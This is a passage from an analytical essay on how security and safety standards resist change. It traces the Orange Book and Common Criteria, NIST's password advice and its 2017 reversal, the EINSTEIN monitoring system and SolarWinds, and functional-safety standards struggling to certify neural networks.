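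The centre's own equipment was another handicap. The centre required developers to convert approved proof tools to run on Multics while researchers were moving to stand-alone machines. Stephen Walker, the Pentagon official who had started the programme, complained that the conversion work used up everyone's energy without advancing the technology. The requirement resembles a competency trap, because the centre's staff knew Multics well and kept making others use it.

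The National Research Council criticised the Orange Book for combining features and assurance in one scale. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to data than about secrecy, but a company that built excellent protection against such changes got no credit for it. The council thought the scale was "especially vulnerable to paradigm shifts" because it was hard to extend.

It recommended having each design independently reviewed before release, then fixing the faults that customers reported. This would have brought products to market sooner, though the first customers would have had less protection. But the council also wanted to keep much of the Orange Book because industry had invested heavily in it, which was partly a sunk-cost argument.

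### The Common Criteria

The centre evaluated only American companies' products, so other countries set up their own schemes. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands agreed on criteria that rated features and assurance separately. A company could then seek a high assurance rating for a simple product without adding military labels. In the late 1990s an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced both the European criteria and the Orange Book. It largely followed the European approach and had seven assurance levels, EAL 1 to EAL 7.

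The new scheme carried out far more evaluations. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, counted 200 to 300 a year from about 2007. But many of the products were smart cards and other specialised devices, and few reached the higher levels. Smith estimated that only 3% to 6% of the products reviewed in security magazines in 2003 and 2004 had passed an evaluation. Private laboratories did most of the American work, and the US scheme licensed the first four in 2000, according to Hardy. A typical EAL 4 evaluation cost between $150,000 and $350,000 and took 9 to 25 months, according to a 2006 government audit cited by Smith.

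For years the laboratories kept asking for extensive design documents. By the late 1990s, independent researchers were publishing faults in commercial software, and evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. Some national schemes began to question the process as early as 2005, and the members eventually concluded that the detailed examinations brought no benefit. Lipner reports that in early 2014 the US scheme said broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

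The United States still evaluates operating systems, but more narrowly, against a list of the features a product must have and the tests it must pass. NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) is a recent version of this list, and its revision history lists a major rewrite in August 2015. Oracle had its Linux 7 system certified at EAL 1, the lowest level of assurance, against an earlier version.

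This is the best example of lock-in in the history. Manufacturers had been complaining about the documents since the 1980s, and the National Research Council had described a feasible alternative in 1991. Yet the practice outlasted both the Orange Book and the government centre that started it. By then laboratories, officials and some manufacturers had organised their work around it. The delay is easier to criticise than the final decision, although that decision rested mostly on experience with ordinary commercial products. That experience shows little about machines built to B3 or A1, because so few existed.

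### Did the research lead nowhere?

Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good. In his view, it sent researchers and manufacturers into "blind alleys", including mandatory access control, formal models of it and excessive documentation. He accepts that it also made manufacturers more aware of security and led to international cooperation.

He has a stake in this judgement because he cancelled DEC's A1 system and later created Microsoft's method for writing more secure software, which relies on how developers work instead of on a government rating. But Honeywell and IBM also found that few people wanted these machines, so that claim doesn't depend on his word.

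Schaefer also took part, and he still defends the seven classes. He considers the Common Criteria "swollen and confusing", and says that almost nothing on sale when he wrote matched the protection of B2 Multics. Yet he agrees with Lipner that slow evaluation drove manufacturers away. They disagree mainly about whether the technical ideas were good.

Schell makes a stronger claim than Schaefer. Aesec (2017), a company that sells a security kernel, quotes him as saying that at least six systems built on such kernels ran for years with no reported security patches. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because few people used these systems and a fault may exist without anyone reporting it. Richard Smith, who worked on LOCK, an NSA project to exceed A1, recalls using Multics systems whose operators did fix faults over time.

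Smith also measured the labor this kind of work required. The core of LOCK took 211,000 hours, or about 105 years of one person's full-time work. In a 90-day study of a mail system built on LOCK, ordinary testers found far more faults than the assurance team did. The proofs could find only violations of properties that someone had written down, so a system could have a flawless proof and still work badly. The proofs still had some value, because a leak of secrets matters more than most faults.

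The explanation that fits the evidence best comes from MacKenzie and Pottinger, who weren't participants. They argue that the technical problems were real, but that slow development, changing computers and a small market made each other worse. They don't call the ideas mistaken, but in 1997 they thought the old approach was unlikely to recover and that businesses wouldn't demand formal proof any time soon.

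The Orange Book's lower classes probably did some good. Daniel Faigin, a security specialist, argues that the C2 requirement pushed Microsoft to build stronger security into Windows NT, the basis for later versions of Windows. Lipner replies, in effect, that manufacturers might have added these features anyway, and nobody can know whether they would have.

### Was it wrong or early?

Mandatory access control has since become common, though few people notice it. In 2000 the NSA released SELinux, which adds it to the Linux operating system. SELinux's main mechanism grew out of research connected with LOCK. Android began enforcing SELinux rules on every process with version 5.0 in late 2014, which put mandatory access control on a huge number of phones. Lipner nevertheless wrote in 2015 that SELinux didn't seem to be in wide use outside specialised government work. Apple's iPhones also use mandatory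 controls to confine apps.

Phones use these controls for a different purpose than the Air Force had in mind. A phone usually has one owner, and the rules mainly protect that person's data and the system from apps. If an attacker takes over one app or service, the rules limit what else they can reach. Engineers write the rules in advance and the owner never has to label a file, which avoids much of the trouble that Pentagon staff had with ADEPT-50. Phone makers also adopted these controls without the proofs and documents that the Orange Book required at its higher classes.

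Formal proof came back separately in 2009, when researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute, completed a machine-checked proof that the code of a small kernel called seL4 does what its specification requires. The Orange Book had dropped this kind of proof along with class A2. The researchers later proved that seL4 can keep different programs' information separate, but that proof doesn't cover covert channels that depend on timing.

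Proof still took a lot of work. The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools. That is about two lines a day, at the bottom of the range for the early 1980s. The kernel's small size helped. SCOMP had about 10,000 lines in its kernel and about as many in trusted programs outside it, and DEC's kernel had almost 50,000 statements.

In 2025 and 2026, AI greatly reduced the work of writing machine-checked proofs. At two to six lines a day, proving DEC's kernel would have taken roughly 40 to 110 years of work. If AI cut that by nine-tenths, it would take 4 to 11 years. Faster proofs also weaken Neumann's objection, because a manufacturer could redo the proof for each new version before releasing it. A separate program checks each step, so an evaluator wouldn't need to trust the AI or read the whole proof.

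People would still have to check that the specification describes the security they want, and that its assumptions about the hardware are true. Proofs that took less work wouldn't have made Bell and LaPadula's rules any easier to use for email. They might have brought DEC's system to market before its hardware was out of date, but they couldn't have guaranteed that the government would buy it.

Proof of code was premature, by about 25 years for a small kernel and longer for large ones. Mandatory access control was useful, but the Orange Book was wrong about who would want it and what for. Its clearest design mistake was to put proof and access control on one scale. Android has mandatory controls without a full proof, and seL4 has a proof for a kernel with few functions, so neither fits the sequence of levels that manufacturers were supposed to follow. European officials had seen the problem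 by about 1990, when they began to rate features and assurance separately.

When the centre turned to C2, it risked abandoning the more ambitious work too early. The NSA and universities limited the loss by continuing to pay for research that the market didn't support. An agency can stop requiring a technology that isn't ready and still pay a few people to develop it, which costs far less than asking a whole industry to build it.

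## Case history: password rules and monitoring at the edge of government networks

One office could rewrite the US government's advice on passwords because the advice, unlike the Orange Book, needed no laboratories or evaluators. The office rewrote it in 2017, though many other organisations kept the old rules. EINSTEIN, a federal system that scans traffic entering and leaving agency networks for known attacks, was much harder to change because it depended on sensors, contracts, agreements with each agency and eventually a statute.

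### How NIST scored passwords

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for civilian federal agencies. In August 2004, NIST described the guideline containing its password advice as recently issued (NIST, 2004), although press accounts usually date the advice to 2003. Bill Burr, a NIST manager, wrote the guideline's appendix on password strength.

The guideline limited the chance that an attacker who knew only a username could guess the password at any time during its life. The limit was 1 in 1,024 at the lowest level of security and 1 in 16,384 at the next. To work out how many wrong guesses a system could safely allow, its designer had to know how hard people's passwords were to guess.

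NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* estimated password strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the work of guessing. The first character counted for 4 bits and the next seven for 2 each, so an eight-character password scored 18. A rule requiring capitals plus symbols or digits added 6 bits, and a check against a list of common passwords added 6 more, for a total of 30. At the stricter level, the system could then allow 2³⁰ ÷ 2¹⁴ = 2¹⁶ wrong guesses, or about 65,000.

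This arithmetic favored complexity rules, since 6 extra bits let a system tolerate 64 times as many guesses. It was also a reason to make passwords expire, since attackers would have less time to guess each one, but a weak reason. In one of NIST's examples, users changed their passwords every two years and the system locked an account for a day after six wrong guesses. An attacker could make only 4,380 guesses in two years and would need almost 30 years to make 65,000.

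In the *Fortune* article *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*, Reilly (2017) attributes a 90-day password-change rule to Burr's appendix. The April 2006 edition has no such rule, and users in its examples change passwords every two or ten years. Frequent changes were already an old custom by then, and had made more sense when slow computers took months to crack a password.

NIST admitted in the appendix that it did "not have much data on the passwords users choose" and called its method "a very rough rule of thumb". Burr had started from experiments from around 1950 in which people guessed the next letter of ordinary English text. He also expected people to satisfy complexity rules in the most predictable way, with a capital at the start and a symbol at the end. According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, he looked for better data,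 found none and was under pressure to finish.

### Tests on real passwords

Better data became available when hackers stole 32 million passwords from RockYou, a company that made applications for social networks, and posted them online. In 2010, Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues used them to test NIST's scores in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*. They ranked five million of the passwords by popularity and tried them in that order against a separate million. The table shows how many they cracked within the number of guesses that NIST's formula allowed at the lowest level of security. NIST's target was for under 0.1% to be cracked.

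| Minimum length | Guesses allowed | Passwords cracked |
|---|---|---|
| 7 characters | 64 | 3.21% |
| 8 characters | 256 | 6.04% |
| 9 characters | 724 | 7.19% |
| 10 characters | 2,048 | 7.12% |

Longer passwords mostly did worse in this test, because NIST's formula overestimated the strength each extra character added and so allowed too many guesses. Banning the 50,000 most common passwords helped a lot, but an attacker with 4,096 guesses still cracked 0.85% of passwords of seven or more characters, almost nine times NIST's target.

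Burr's prediction about workarounds also proved right. Among passwords that mixed digits with other characters, 77% had the digits at the end. Weir and colleagues could crack 11% of these passwords by adding a single "1" to the end of each guess.

None of the passwords came from corporate logins, where people may take more care. RockYou also had no uniform password rules, so Weir and colleagues had to sort existing passwords by length instead of observing how people responded to different rules. Requiring a digit did noticeably slow the kind of long attack a thief can run on a stolen password file. Complexity rules therefore had some value, but they protected against online guessing much less than NIST's scores implied.

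Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested whether making passwords expire shuts out someone who has stolen one. They had the successive passwords of more than 7,700 defunct accounts at their university, and wrote a program that made small changes to an old password to guess the new one, such as changing "tarheels#1" to "tArheels#1" (Schneier on Security, *Frequent Password Changes Is a Bad Security Idea*). With unlimited guesses, the program succeeded for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. At a login page that allowed only a few guesses, it succeeded for 17%.

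Expiry still shut out this simulated attacker in most accounts. The true share may be higher, because Zhang and colleagues first had to crack the passwords themselves, which probably tilted their sample towards weak ones. They also had no similar accounts without expiry, so they couldn't test the common complaint that expiry makes people choose weaker passwords. But even when expiry works, a thief has the password for an average of 45 days under a 90-day limit, which is plenty of time to copy files or set up another way in.

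### The reversal

NIST published a complete rewrite in June 2017. It told organisations not to require regular password changes, and to require a change only if they believed someone had stolen the password. Bentham's Gaze, a security research blog, notes that the new version largely followed British guidance from 2015. Burr, by then retired, told the *Wall Street Journal*: "Much of what I did I now regret."

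The next revision, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), turned the advice against requiring regular changes into a prohibition and also banned rules that demand particular types of character. A password must now have at least 15 characters if it is the only protection, or eight if the user also needs something else, such as a security key. Systems must reject common or previously stolen passwords and force a change if there is evidence of theft. NIST now points out that complexity gives no protection against an attacker who tricks people into revealing their passwords or records their keystrokes.

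Ordinary regulatory lag explains NIST's delay between 2010 and 2017 at least as well as lock-in does. A better method was available, since the old appendix already described a check against common passwords, and NIST could have known about both studies in 2010. But there is little sign that NIST was committed to the old approach, because it had called its own estimates rough and asked for better data. Even a document can take years to revise. The 2025 revision took almost four years, with two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments, according to NIST (2025).

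### Rules that outlived the guideline

Other organisations had copied NIST's advice into their own rules, which NIST couldn't change. *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (2023) found that 42.1% of websites had rules matching NIST's 2004 guidance, compared with 30.8% for the 2017 version. Another 16.7% matched guidance from 1985. A match doesn't prove that a site followed NIST, since an undemanding rule may fit an old standard by chance. Still, six years after NIST issued the new advice, most sites had evidently not adopted it.

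Universities are a clearer case because many publish their policies. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (2024) found that, of 135 institutions, 27% required everyone to change passwords regularly, 10% required it of some people and 13% recommended it. Among US public colleges and universities, 55% had a requirement. Some institutions deliberately disregarded NIST's advice. Others seem to have compromised by keeping the requirement but setting an interval longer than 90 days.

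Contracts also kept the old advice in use. The 2022 version of the payment-card industry's security standard still called for a change every 90 days where a password was the only protection, unless the company continually reassessed each account's risk. Businesses must accept this standard to take cards, so NIST can't release them from it. Administrators may also have kept the familiar rule for fear of blame, since they would have to explain dropping it if a break-in soon followed but were unlikely to be asked why they had kept it.

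Even federal agencies needed an order to drop their old password rules. In January 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave them a year to remove rules that required special characters or regular password changes, four and a half years after NIST had withdrawn its support for regular changes.

### How EINSTEIN looks for attacks

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched EINSTEIN in 2003 to monitor agencies' internet connections. The first version recorded which computers communicated and when. In 2009 DHS added signature matching. A signature is a pattern from a known attack, such as a string of code from a virus. Sensors compare traffic with a list of signatures. If they find a match, they alert an analyst, who decides whether the attack is real and, if so, contacts the agency. From 2013 internet providers also began blocking some malicious traffic before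 it reached agencies.

GAO's *Information Security* (2016) reports that EINSTEIN had 228 sensors and more than 9,000 signatures, of which about 2,300 were active at any time. Signature matching is simple and works well against attacks that someone has already seen and described. It can't recognise a new attack, and an attacker may escape detection by altering an old one.

Encryption weakens signature matching because a sensor can detect an encrypted message and where it is going, but can't read it. Attackers can therefore hide harmful code inside encrypted traffic. Sensors can also miss cloud email, because messages kept on a company's servers may never pass through an agency's own connection, where the sensor is. Two of the five agencies GAO examined used cloud email, and DHS had no easy way to protect it.

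Another method, anomaly detection, records what normal traffic looks like and then searches for departures from it. This can reveal previously unseen attacks, but unusual traffic is often harmless, so analysts may face many false alarms. In 2007, NIST recommended combining signatures with other methods, two years before DHS deployed a system that used signatures alone. DHS officials told GAO that they had always intended the system to rely only on signatures.

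### What GAO tested

GAO began its audit in June 2014 and published the results in January 2016. Its best-known finding is that EINSTEIN had signatures for only 6% of the weaknesses GAO checked. GAO took the 489 weaknesses published in 2014 for five common programs, including Adobe Flash and Microsoft Office, and found that EINSTEIN's signatures covered 29 of them at least partly. Coverage of individual programs ranged from 1.2% to 80%. The 6% is not a detection rate, because nobody sent attacks through the system to see how many it would catch.

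The figure could overstate or understate how well the system detects attacks. Many published weaknesses are never exploited, so a system could miss most of them and still catch most attacks. But a signature on the list may fail to detect a real attack, especially if the traffic is encrypted.

EINSTEIN did much better against 12 advanced threats (skilled and persistent groups of attackers). GAO judged its coverage reasonable for eight and partial for the other four. DHS officials said the system was really meant to stop these groups, and that agencies' own security products should deal with common weaknesses. That is a fair answer to the 6% figure, but it makes the reliance on signatures harder to defend, because the officials also said that such attackers often use weaknesses nobody has announced yet, and that they couldn't write signatures for those in advance.

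DHS had spent more than $1.2 billion on the programme by the end of fiscal 2014, and expected the total to reach about $5.7 billion by fiscal 2018. Yet it couldn't say what the system was worth. It measured the share of traffic that sensors monitored (88.5% across 23 agencies) and how quickly it reported incidents, but not how accurate or useful the reports were. EINSTEIN identified 297 incidents in fiscal 2014. GAO checked 24 notices to agencies, and DHS had no evidence that it had sent 12 of them. Like the transport department's scale for vehicle radio, these measures of activity were weak evidence of safety.

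DHS agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations, including one to study whether EINSTEIN could also detect departures from normal traffic. The audit shows that DHS knew the limits of signatures well before the system's most famous failure. Because GAO asked only for a feasibility study, the audit does not show that a better system was ready to install.

### SolarWinds and zero trust

In 2020 attackers whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the code, and the attackers then broke into nine federal agencies. EINSTEIN didn't detect them. FireEye, a private security company, discovered the operation in December 2020 after finding that it had been hacked itself.

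EINSTEIN had no signature to match, because the code was new and arrived in a genuine update from a trusted supplier. Anomaly detection might also have failed, because the code stayed inactive for up to two weeks and then disguised its messages as ordinary Orion traffic. Although the intrusion is therefore good evidence that signatures were not enough, it does little to show that the alternative GAO suggested would have worked.

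EINSTEIN was still useful afterwards. Once investigators knew which internet addresses the attackers had used, officials could search the system's records for agencies that had contacted those addresses.

The government's main response was to rely less on the edge of the network. Under the older approach, agencies placed a good deal of trust in computers inside their networks. Under "zero trust", an agency checks who is making each request, from which device, and whether that person needs the data, wherever the request comes from. These checks wouldn't have kept the bad update out, but they could have limited what the attackers reached next.

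OMB ordered agencies to move to zero trust in the same January 2022 memorandum in which it told them to drop their old password rules. They had until the end of September 2024 to meet goals such as adopting logins that resist fake websites. OMB also told agencies to encrypt web traffic even inside their own networks. Encryption protects the traffic from spies but leaves less for signature-matching sensors to read, so OMB had in effect accepted that inspecting traffic at the edge would become less useful.

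### A document and a system

NIST could abandon its old password advice by publishing a new text. A similar change to EINSTEIN would have required DHS to alter equipment at internet providers, some of it in classified facilities, and its arrangements with every agency. In 2015, 16 of 23 large civilian agencies had signed agreements to use the blocking service, but only five were receiving it. One agency had to work out whether the laws protecting its data allowed it to take part.

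Congress added another obstacle in December 2015, when it required agencies to use the system. The law's sunset clause would have ended DHS's authority after seven years, but Congress extended that authority when it was due to expire. A sunset clause requires legislators to decide whether to renew a programme, but they can renew it without examining whether its method still works.

DHS could change some things quickly. In May 2012 it dropped a plan to install its own blocking equipment, which would have cost too much to run, and paid internet providers for the service instead. It changed who did the matching but kept the signatures, perhaps because cost overruns appear in the budget, while missed attacks usually go unrecorded.

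But documents also have a disadvantage. A change to NIST's guideline reaches only those who choose, or have, to follow it, while a change to EINSTEIN's central list of signatures reaches every sensor. NIST dropped its old approach sooner than DHS did, but millions of people still had to change their passwords for no good reason.

### Do the old layers still help?

DHS officials defended EINSTEIN as one of several layers of security that together give an attacker more chances to fail. Attackers reuse old methods because old methods often still work. In 2015 DHS's response team estimated that installing software fixes would prevent up to 85% of spear-phishing attacks, which use deceptive messages tailored to the target. Signatures can catch attacks on weaknesses that already have a fix. Some smaller agencies also had no strong detection system of their own.

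An extra layer of security helps only if it catches attacks that the other layers miss. Suppose an agency's own system catches 80 of every 100 known attacks and EINSTEIN catches 50. If EINSTEIN catches half of the 20 that the agency misses, it stops ten more attacks. If both systems use the same signatures, it may stop none. This overlap was a real concern because most of EINSTEIN's signatures were available in commercial products, and DHS acknowledged that many agencies' own systems probably had more signatures than EINSTEIN. The argument for layers is therefore much stronger for a small agency with little protection than for a large one.

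By 2026 the main question was whether the government would drop EINSTEIN too quickly. The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 included no money for the National Cybersecurity Protection System, EINSTEIN's formal name, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. That need not mean switching off the sensors. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of DHS that runs EINSTEIN, had already begun moving some of the system's functions into a newer programme, the Cyber Analytic and Data System. But Cybersecurity Dive reports that the same request would cut that programme's funding by 55%.

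Zero trust is a reason to spend less on sensors at the edge, but it doesn't show that they are useless. To judge the cut, Congress would need to know how many attacks EINSTEIN stops that other defenses wouldn't. In 2016, after spending more than a billion dollars on the system, DHS didn't have that figure.

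## Case history: safety standards for software written before deep learning

NIST could withdraw its password rules because it had something better to recommend, but the committees that write safety standards for software had no replacement for theirs when deep learning took off in the early 2010s. Their standards assume that people write a program line by line. A neural network gets its behaviour from training, in which a computer adjusts many numbers, called weights, until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. Carmakers wanted to use networks for jobs such as recognising pedestrians, but they had no good way to show under the standards that a network was safe.

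### Requirements, traces and coverage

Under the older approach, engineers write down everything the software must do, divide each requirement into smaller ones and write code for each. They also link every requirement to its code and tests in a record, a practice called traceability. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, gives the example of a requirement to shut down a reactor when the pressure is too high. Engineers turn this into a named pressure sensor, a rule in a controller and a command to a named valve. An inspector can follow the links in either direction and question any line of code that isn't linked to a requirement.

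Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests run, which is called structural coverage. If no test runs a piece of code, the engineers may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the code may do something nobody asked for.

Aviation has some of the strictest test coverage rules. According to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), authorities in the United States, Europe and Canada approve commercial aircraft software mainly under DO-178C, a standard that grades software from level A (most critical) to level E. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome.

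Measuring coverage is useful because an unintended behaviour in ordinary software usually has its own code, which the measurement can reveal. Even full coverage does not prove that the software works.

### Full coverage of a faulty network

Suppose engineers train a tiny network to decide when a car should brake. Its inputs are the distance to the vehicle ahead, *d*, in metres, and the speed at which the gap is closing, *v*, in metres per second. The car should brake if a collision is less than two seconds away, which means if *d* < 2*v*. After training, the network has two neurons, each of which replaces a negative result with zero:

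- *h*₁ = max(0, 2*v* − *d*)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *d* − 100)

The network multiplies each result by a weight, adds the products, and brakes if the total is above zero. Both weights are 1, but the weight on *h*₂ should be 0, so the car brakes for anything more than 100 metres away.

| Closing speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Does the car brake? | Is that right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 110 | 10 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
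| 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 20 | 150 | 0 | 50 | Yes | No |

The test at 60 metres per second runs every line of the code, and together with the test at 10 metres per second it exercises both outcomes of every decision. Each decision has only one condition, so these two tests meet even the level A coverage rule. The network passes both tests, but the last row shows that it would brake hard for a vehicle 7.5 seconds away.

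If a programmer had made the same mistake, the program would contain an instruction to brake when the distance exceeds 100 metres, and an inspector would find no requirement for it. In the network, the mistake is a weight of 1 that should be 0, and the code is the same as in a correct network. An engineer could find the error by reading the weights of a network this small, but an image-recognition network may have millions of weights, few of which mean anything on their own.

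*DeepXplore* (2017) reports the same problem in real networks. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code for every network tested, but never activated more than 34% of the neurons. In three networks that recognise everyday objects in images, they activated 1.5% or less. *DeepXplore* proposes measuring coverage by neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is more demanding, but it isn't enough either, because the test at 60 metres per second activates both neurons in the braking network and misses the fault.

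### What IEC 61508 says about AI

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, and other committees have adapted it for cars, machinery and other products. It grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding, and lists suitable techniques for each level.

Engineers often describe IEC 61508 as banning AI, usually citing an entry that covers only the use of AI to correct faults. The entry is in Table A.2 in Part 3 of the current edition, from 2010, which deals with the design of software architecture. The table gives no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4. Lundteigen writes that this edition does not permit AI, but also explains that engineers may still use a technique with that label if they justify it. *AI at work* (2021) points out that Part 7 of the same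 standard describes AI as a very efficient way to predict and correct faults.

Deleting the entry would therefore achieve little. The larger obstacle is that the standard was written for software with a correct specification, understandable code and predictable behaviour. A neural network's specification is only implicit in its training data, and reviewers can't check its weights as they would check code. In 2020, *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* found no technical document that set concrete requirements for making such a system comply with functional safety standards. To show that the standards committees were locked in before then, a critic would need to identify what they should have adopted instead.

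International committees have since begun to fill the gap. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), or TR 5469, discusses how to use AI in safety systems, but as a technical report it provides information without setting requirements. A more formal specification, TS 22440, is still in preparation. According to BSI, the British standards body, it will cover AI used to design and check safety functions and AI within the functions themselves. The comment period on a draft of its third part, listed as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, closed in April 2026. IEC 61508 itself is also due for a new edition. National committees finished voting on a draft of Part 3 in May 2025, and the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) listed a forecast publication date of September 2026.

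### Cars and ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the version of IEC 61508 for road vehicles (*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2019). In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined all ten parts of the standard's first edition to find where machine learning would cause difficulty.

The most basic difficulty was that nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian, because people understand such categories partly through examples. A training set takes the place of the specification, but it can't include every pedestrian a car might meet. Salay and colleagues thought engineers could still specify some things, such as what data to collect, and write partial rules, such as one rejecting any supposed pedestrian more than nine feet tall.

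ISO 26262 also defined a hazard as harm from a malfunction. A driver who stops watching the road because automated steering usually works well is in danger even if nothing malfunctions. ISO later dealt with much of this problem in a separate standard, ISO 21448, which it published in full in 2022.

Salay and colleagues then checked the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 listed for individual software components. About 40% of them did not apply to a trained network. For example, a rule against using the same variable name for different things helps people read code, but it has no equivalent in a set of weights. Other techniques still applied. Engineers can test how a system copes with faults by breaking connections in a network or changing its weights at random, much as they would insert errors into a program.

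The list suited languages such as C so closely that it also made other mature styles of programming hard to approve. This is better evidence of lock-in than the lack of rules for machine learning, since those styles were already well understood. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard state the purpose of each technique instead of its details. For example, it could require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and let engineers choose them. Such a standard would go out of date more slowly but, like performance-based rules, would require more skilled assessors.

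"An Analysis of ISO 26262: Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software" recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Companies including Tesla and Wayve have since built driving systems around end-to-end networks. The recommendation may still be right, because companies' adoption of a design doesn't show that it is safe. But if ISO had made it a firm rule in 2018, the committee would have faced pressure to reverse it within a few years.

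A follow-up paper, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted every requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 for networks trained on labelled examples. It also warned that understanding of the subject was "still in its infancy". The second edition of the standard, which ISO issued that December, had no specific provisions for machine learning.

The main extension came six years later, in December 2024, when ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles. It covers how to set safety requirements for an AI component, choose its data, limit the effects of its errors and assemble the evidence that it is safe enough. It supplements ISO 26262, so carmakers still use the older methods for ordinary software. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, with less agreement than a full standard needs. It must review the PAS after three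 years and either convert it to a full standard or withdraw it after six, which works much like a sunset clause.

### Aviation's seven-year wait

DO-178C has the same problem with traceability. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that engineers can't establish how a component's requirements relate to its learned parameters. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) identifies the same gap between requirements and code.

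In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, set up a joint committee on AI. Its gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), explained why engineers couldn't rely on the existing standards. The committee released a draft of the resulting standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for comment in August 2025, as EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced. At the time it hoped to publish the final version in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A companion analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, isn't due until June 2027.

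The seven-year delay looks more like regulatory lag than lock-in, even though seven years is a long time in deep learning. The committee considered the old standards inadequate from the start, but it had to solve a hard technical problem and get companies, authorities and universities on two continents to agree on the solution.

If engineers freeze a neural network's weights after training, it can give the same answer to the same input every time. EUROCAE's description of the committee's task could therefore mislead people when it says that AI, unlike other aircraft software, has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". The braking network in the example is deterministic and still dangerous. The harder problem is that engineers can't predict what a large network will do with an input they haven't tried.

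The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started work without waiting for the committee, joining Daedalean, a company developing AI for aircraft, to study ways to gain confidence in neural networks. Like the small trial in the earlier switching example, this let EASA's staff learn about the new method without giving up the old one.

### Was it safer to say no?

The best defence of the committees is that nobody knew how to show that a neural network was safe enough. Ordinary testing can't establish the low failure rates that the strictest safety levels demand. If a system runs for *n* hours without a dangerous failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. The SIL 3 limit for continuous use is one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without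 a dangerous failure, or more than 3,400 years on a single machine.

Lundteigen reports that Exida, a certification company, also suggests 30 million hours of operation before treating equipment as proven in use. A thousand machines running continuously could collect that in 3.4 years. But a software update can invalidate earlier experience, and retraining a network is a large update. A company that retrained its network every year would never reach the target with a thousand machines. Standards committees had good reason to consider how engineers build software as well as how often it fails.

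The calculation is easier for a safety function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown. For these functions, IEC 61508 limits the chance of failure each time the function is needed. At SIL 3 this limit is 1 in 1,000, and about 3,000 tests without a failure would support it. Running that many tests is practical for some systems, provided the tests resemble the emergencies the system will face. A blanket refusal to consider a neural network is harder to defend in these cases.

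The harm done by refusing to allow a neural network also depends on the alternatives. An ordinary program can shut down a reactor at high pressure, so using a network there would add uncertainty for little benefit. No ordinary program recognises pedestrians nearly as well as a network does, so a carmaker that can't use one may have to leave out a feature that would save lives. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from a British engineering institution, recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe. That advice works well for the reactor, but in pedestrian detection caution can also lead to deaths.

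Engineers can often avoid the choice by putting an ordinary safety system around the AI. For example, a neural network can control a factory robot while a light barrier stops the robot if a worker crosses its beam. This works less well for a robot that moves freely among people. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) therefore proposes replacing fixed tables of techniques with assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for its use. It can handle new technology because it doesn't depend on a list of approved methods. But a company writes the case for its own product and may overlook evidence that the product is unsafe, so much depends on the reviewer.

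Europe's railway committee remains cautious about AI. In April 2026 it circulated a draft amendment to its software standard, *Railway Applications*, that left the recommendations on AI in safety functions unchanged, mainly because no mature, widely accepted standards existed for checking such systems. This is reasonable for one committee, but if every committee waited for those standards, none would write them.

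The same draft gives guidance on using AI as a tool, for example to write code or suggest tests. The result is ordinary software, which engineers can trace and measure as before. It would therefore be a mistake to abandon coverage and traceability because they fail for neural networks, and they may become more valuable as AI writes more code. They do need some independent checking, because if one AI system writes the requirements, the code and the tests, it may repeat the same misunderstanding in all three, and every link between them will look correct.

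### The FDA approves changes in advance

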